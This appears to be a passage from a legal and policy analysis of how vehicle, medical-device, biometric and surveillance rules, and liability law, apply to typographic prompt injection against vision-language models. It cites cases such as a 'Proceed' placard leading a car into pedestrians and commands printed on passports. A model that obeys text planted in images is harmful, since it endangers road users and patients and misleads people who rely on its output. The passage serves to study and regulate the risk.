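The new UN rules on automated driving don't depend on this argument. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted them in two versions, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, one for each of two treaties. According to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), they cover automation levels 3 to 5, in which the system does all the driving at least some of the time. The system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. A careful driver wouldn't drive into pedestrians because a placard said "Proceed", so a car that did would fall short whether or not the placard counted as a cyberattack.

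The same standard may give little protection against a convincing fake detour sign, since that could fool a careful driver too. It also doesn't guarantee a test. According to the session reports published with UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), the rules rely less on pass/fail tests than on the maker's safety management, its monitoring of cars in service, and a "safety case", a documented argument that the system is safe. If a maker leaves misleading signs out of its safety case, an assessor has to notice the omission. An example in the guidance document would make the assessor more likely to notice it.

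These rules are not yet in force either. A UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected them to take effect in January 2027. Countries that use the second version, such as Canada, must first write it into national law. China says its own regulation builds on the draft and adds detail, which matters for XPENG's planned robotaxis. The European Union already has a similarly broad rule, which requires makers of fully automated vehicles to document that the driving system poses no unreasonable safety risk.

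American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and none of those standards seems to deal with how a model interprets text. The safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), sought comments on the draft UN rule in January, partly to inform possible domestic rules. In June, NHTSA published 14 final rules to remove obsolete text from its standards, according to Covington's *Federal vehicle safety at midyear* (2026). NHTSA can force a recall if a car has a safety defect, but usually only after the car is on the road.

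### Medical devices and general chatbots

US law requires makers of medical devices that can connect to the internet to give reasonable assurance that the devices are secure and to plan how to fix weaknesses found after sale. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance recommends that makers model likely threats and try to break into their own devices. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices is more relevant because it lists model evasion, in which someone crafts an input to make a model err, as a threat. FDA guidance is not binding, and neither document seems to specifically address attacks that use readable text in an image. An FDA reviewer could still ask a maker to test for these attacks before clearing software that drafts radiology reports.

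An honest mistake in a note on a slide isn't a security threat, so a security review might overlook it. The mistake is more likely to come up when the maker shows that the device works on realistic images, if some of those images carry wrong notes.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) requires makers to develop medical software according to the state of the art, including in risk management and information security. As more attacks are published, it becomes harder to argue that a state-of-the-art process can ignore them. Software that informs a diagnosis generally needs an outside assessment under this regulation, which makes it high-risk under the AI Act.

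Both systems regulate a product according to the use its maker intends. A company that sells a general chatbot and doesn't promote it for diagnosis mostly stays outside the device rules, even if doctors upload scans to it. If the company advertised the chatbot for reading scans, it would need authorisation in the United States, because the American exemption for some decision-support software excludes software that analyses medical images. A doctor who uses an unauthorised chatbot is subject to professional duties, privacy law and the hospital's policy. None of these requires anyone to test the chatbot for prompt injection.

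A European hospital that builds its own diagnostic tool around a general model may count as the manufacturer under the device rules, though these conditionally exempt devices that a hospital makes and uses itself. Under the AI Act, an organisation that gives a general system a high-risk purpose can become its legal provider, so from August 2028 the hospital might have to meet the Article 15 duty for a model whose weights and training data it has never had access to.

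### Face checks and their test standards

The AI Act treats remote biometric identification as high-risk, but excludes systems that only verify that people are who they claim to be. According to the European Commission's *Biometrics* page, comparing faces from stadium cameras with a database after an incident is high-risk, but using biometrics to unlock a phone, log in to a bank or control access to a building is not.

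The exclusion is a poor match for the risk of prompt injection. It usually exempts an online identity check that uses a language model to read passports from the high-risk duties, while those duties still apply to a face search that can't follow instructions. The exclusion makes sense if lawmakers are mainly worried about people being identified without taking part, but it leaves security to other laws and to customers.

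Buyers of face checks often rely on two test standards. ISO/IEC 30107 covers presentation attacks, such as masks and printed photographs. Under its section on testing, evaluators measure how often a system accepts each kind of attack as genuine and how often it rejects genuine users. CEN/TS 18099, a European technical specification, covers biometric injection attacks, which bypass the camera and feed a false image into the system. Neither standard tests for prompt injection. Both concern the face or other body feature, not the document, so a product could do well on both and still obey a command printed on a passport.

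A laboratory could still extend the first test quite easily by treating "printed photograph with misleading text" as a separate kind of attack. In an invented example, a spoof detector misses 2 of 100 plain photographs, 3 of 100 screen replays and 4 of 100 masks, but 40 of 100 photographs with added text. Its overall miss rate across the 400 attempts is about 12%, which hides the problem. ISO/IEC 30107 calls for a separate rate for each kind of attack, so a report that followed it would show the 40%.

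### Surveillance: public and private buyers

Under the AI Act, whether a police system is high-risk depends on its purpose. In the European Commission's *Law Enforcement* examples, software is high-risk if it singles out possible suspects from witnesses' descriptions and other personal data, but not if it detects weapons, suspicious parcels or a fighting stance without identifying anyone. A text search for "man in a red jacket" could be classified either way, depending on how the maker describes the product and what other data it uses.

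The boundary is especially hard to apply to a VLM because it can answer almost any question about a picture. The same model could report a raised arm in one alert and describe an angry man in the next. According to the Commission's biometrics examples, a police body camera that analyses posture, movement and faces to judge whether someone is likely to fight counts as emotion recognition, which is high-risk.

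Similar categories apply to private buyers in the EU, apart from the rules specific to policing. Data protection law also requires any organisation that holds a written record about an identifiable person to keep it accurate and secure. Someone falsely accused in a summary therefore has a right to have it corrected, but must first find out that it exists. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will add general security duties for connected products, including many cameras. Makers will have to assess cybersecurity risks, but it is unclear whether a poster in front of the lens counts as one.

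The United States has no comparable federal law for surveillance AI. Some cities require officials to approve police surveillance tools, and some states restrict the collection of face data, but these rules mainly protect privacy. An American police force or shop that wants evidence of how a system handles misleading text would probably have to require it in the purchase contract.

### Who would answer for the harm?

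Someone who puts up a sign to cause a crash would be liable for the harm and would probably have committed a crime. Many places already ban fake traffic signs. It is less clear whether they would also have committed a computer crime, since those laws usually refer to unauthorised access or to sending data or commands to a computer. Courts don't seem to have decided whether holding up a placard counts as either. The victim may also never find the attacker, or the attacker may be unable to pay.

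Who faces the next claim depends on who was driving. Under UN rules on driver assistance, drivers "always remain responsible for vehicle control", according to UNECE. A driver who lets an assisted car follow a strange sign into a crossing would therefore have a weak defence, although the carmaker might share the blame. If the car was driverless, the claim would more likely be against the operator, the manufacturer or their insurers.

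The EU's new Product Liability Directive should make claims against manufacturers easier. It covers products that go on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. In technically difficult cases, courts can presume the defect or the causal link. A manufacturer can't reduce its liability just because a third party, such as an attacker, also contributed to the harm.

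The main difficulty is deciding whether the product was defective. A car that obeys a handwritten "Proceed" while people are crossing is almost certainly defective, but one that follows a perfect copy of an official detour sign may not be, because there are limits to the safety people are entitled to expect. Makers can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time, but researchers have published typographic attacks since 2021. In the United States, where state law governs most such claims, the maker might argue that the attacker's crime was the true cause of the harm. That argument weakens as published research makes the crime more foreseeable.

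When a wrong label on a tissue slide misleads a model, there is no attacker. The hospital might be held responsible for the label, the clinician for approving the result without checking the tissue, and the software company for selling a model that follows labels even when they are wrong. How a court would divide the blame is unsettled, particularly if the company's instructions warned users to check every result. That warning is a weaker defence if the company also sold the product as a way to spend less time checking.

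Victims of a false surveillance summary may have the least protection. The new directive covers property damage, loss of data and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, but not a damaged reputation or a lost job. In the EU, victims could seek compensation under data protection law from the organisation that kept the false record. In the United States, they could sue for defamation, but it is unsettled who, if anyone, is at fault when a model writes a false sentence because of words on someone else's sign.
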